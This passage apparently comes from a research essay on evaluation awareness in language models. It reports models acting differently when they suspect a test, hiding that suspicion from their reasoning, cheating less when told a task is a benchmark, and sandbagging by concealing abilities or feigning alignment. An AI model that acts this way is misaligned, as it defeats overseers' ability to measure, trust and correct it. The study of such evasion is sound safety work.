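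Recognizing an evaluation can make a model look worse as well as better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

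The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warnings as an attack. The guesses were not randomly assigned, so the cases that models guessed correctly may also have been easier. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. Still, an observer who saw only the failures might conclude that respecting warnings is not one of the models' objectives.

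A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so 11.0% of the time. An experimenter who searched only the models' written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.5 was better at recognising tests.

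Donnelly and colleagues then used the planting method to check tools for detecting unspoken awareness in a model. They trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it classified its situation as an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tested whether three families of interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity, could predict when the symbol would appear. None did so reliably, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

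Anthropic reports estimates based on internal activity. In automated audits, a judge decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about such figures, although the two methods differ.

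Perturbing the component's information can measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

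The small change for Fable 5.1 could mean that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test, or that it recognised the test without the extra line. The large change for Fable 5.2 is also ambiguous, because the extra line may have told the model what the task's designers cared about. A useful comparison would add a line saying that the designers dislike shortcuts, without mentioning a test.

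An experimenter can add this check to any perturbation study by running every condition with and without a line about testing. Suppose removing a tool makes a component choose the archive 30 points more often. If the effect is about the same with the line, that is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on suspicion of a test. If the line reduces the effect to 5 points, the experimenter can't assume the component would respond to the missing tool the same way in ordinary use.

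Making the experiment more realistic also helps, but this is getting harder. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, newer models more easily notice synthetic data and inconsistent tool results, even in simulations built from real conversations. The replay protocol is vulnerable to this problem because a model could notice when a recorded message no longer fits the conversation.

### What a failure to act shows

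A component that never uses a certain tool during an experiment may be unable to use it or may prefer not to. If the component recognises the test, another possible explanation is that it can use the tool but avoids it because hiding that ability serves its objective better.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse this possibility with the economics of private information. In their model, an AI system's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs and the quality of its information. The designer doesn't know the type, and uses tests to decide what to reward or permit. The key assumption is that a system can conceal its capabilities but cannot counterfeit them. If A(t) is the set of actions available to type t, then t can pass for another type s when

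A(t) ⊇ A(s)

and t's information is at least as useful as that of s for every decision. A system that can solve hard problems can fail them on purpose, but one that can't solve them has no way to pass.

Success is stronger evidence about an agent's ability than failure, because an agent can fail at something it is able to do. Suppose an agent retrieves the right document from a database in 90% of routine tasks but only 20% of tests. It can do so at least 90% of the time on tasks like the routine ones, so a general inability can't explain the low test score. If it had scored 20% on both, we would know only that it can succeed at least 20% of the time. Success is weaker evidence when a test is easy to pass by luck, so finding a six-digit code shows more ability than answering a yes-or-no question correctly.

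Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a component's objective than a correct solution is about its ability, because a component with a different objective can often make the choices its designers hope to see. Bergemann and colleagues count both pretending to be better aligned and pretending to be less capable as misreports.

A component can look as if it is deliberately concealing misconduct even if it doesn't understand its situation and no system ever reasoned about being tested. If developers retrain every system whose misconduct they detect, the systems that remain will include those whose misconduct happens to escape detection.

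Whether tests help the designer depends on how a system's capability relates to its preferences. In one simplified example, the designer uses test results to decide which actions to permit. Testing lets the designer do as well as if they knew the system's type when more capable systems have preferences closer to the designer's. If greater capability instead comes with preferences further from the designer's, testing doesn't help, and the designer does best by giving every system the same permissions.

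A component's failure to act is most informative about its objective when it had nothing to gain from failing. If an experimenter plans to restrict any agent that can use a tool, an agent's failure to use it is not proof of inability, because the agent could gain by hiding the ability. The experimenter can instead find a task in which using the tool would serve every objective still under consideration. If the agent uses the tool there, inability can't explain why it avoided the same tool in a similar task.

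### Are a language model's preferences stable enough to recover?

All of this assumes that the system has an objective, which is disputed for language models. Bergemann and colleagues take the practical position that "preferences" can be shorthand for coherent choices. They cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025) as an example of evidence that AI systems choose coherently, and expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent.

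The Werewolf experiment offers some support, because agents with the same objective reasoned similarly across games even though the victims, speaking order and course of the discussion changed. However, the prompt stated the objective, so the result shows that a model can pursue an assigned objective consistently, but not whether it has stable preferences of its own.

The opposing evidence comes from small changes that should not affect a model's choices but do, such as the order of the options in the experiment by Ray and colleagues and the arbitrary numbers in Kraishan's. If a model prefers a to b in one wording and b to a in another, an objective fitted to the first wording will mispredict the model's choice in the second.

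These findings are compatible if a model's preferences are coherent within one context but differ between contexts. Bergemann and colleagues similarly note that an AI system's preferences usually depend on its instructions. This variation would be less of a problem for components than for general-purpose chatbots, because a component often keeps the same role and instructions throughout its use. The experimenter could then try to recover the objective a component has under its instructions, and vary the wording of the task to find out how widely that objective holds.

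If the objective is allowed to change with every prompt, any record of choices can be explained, just as it can by assuming that a decision-maker has enough selves. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance which prompts count as the same context, fit one objective to the choices in some of them, and check whether it predicts choices in the others better than the rival explanation based on habit.
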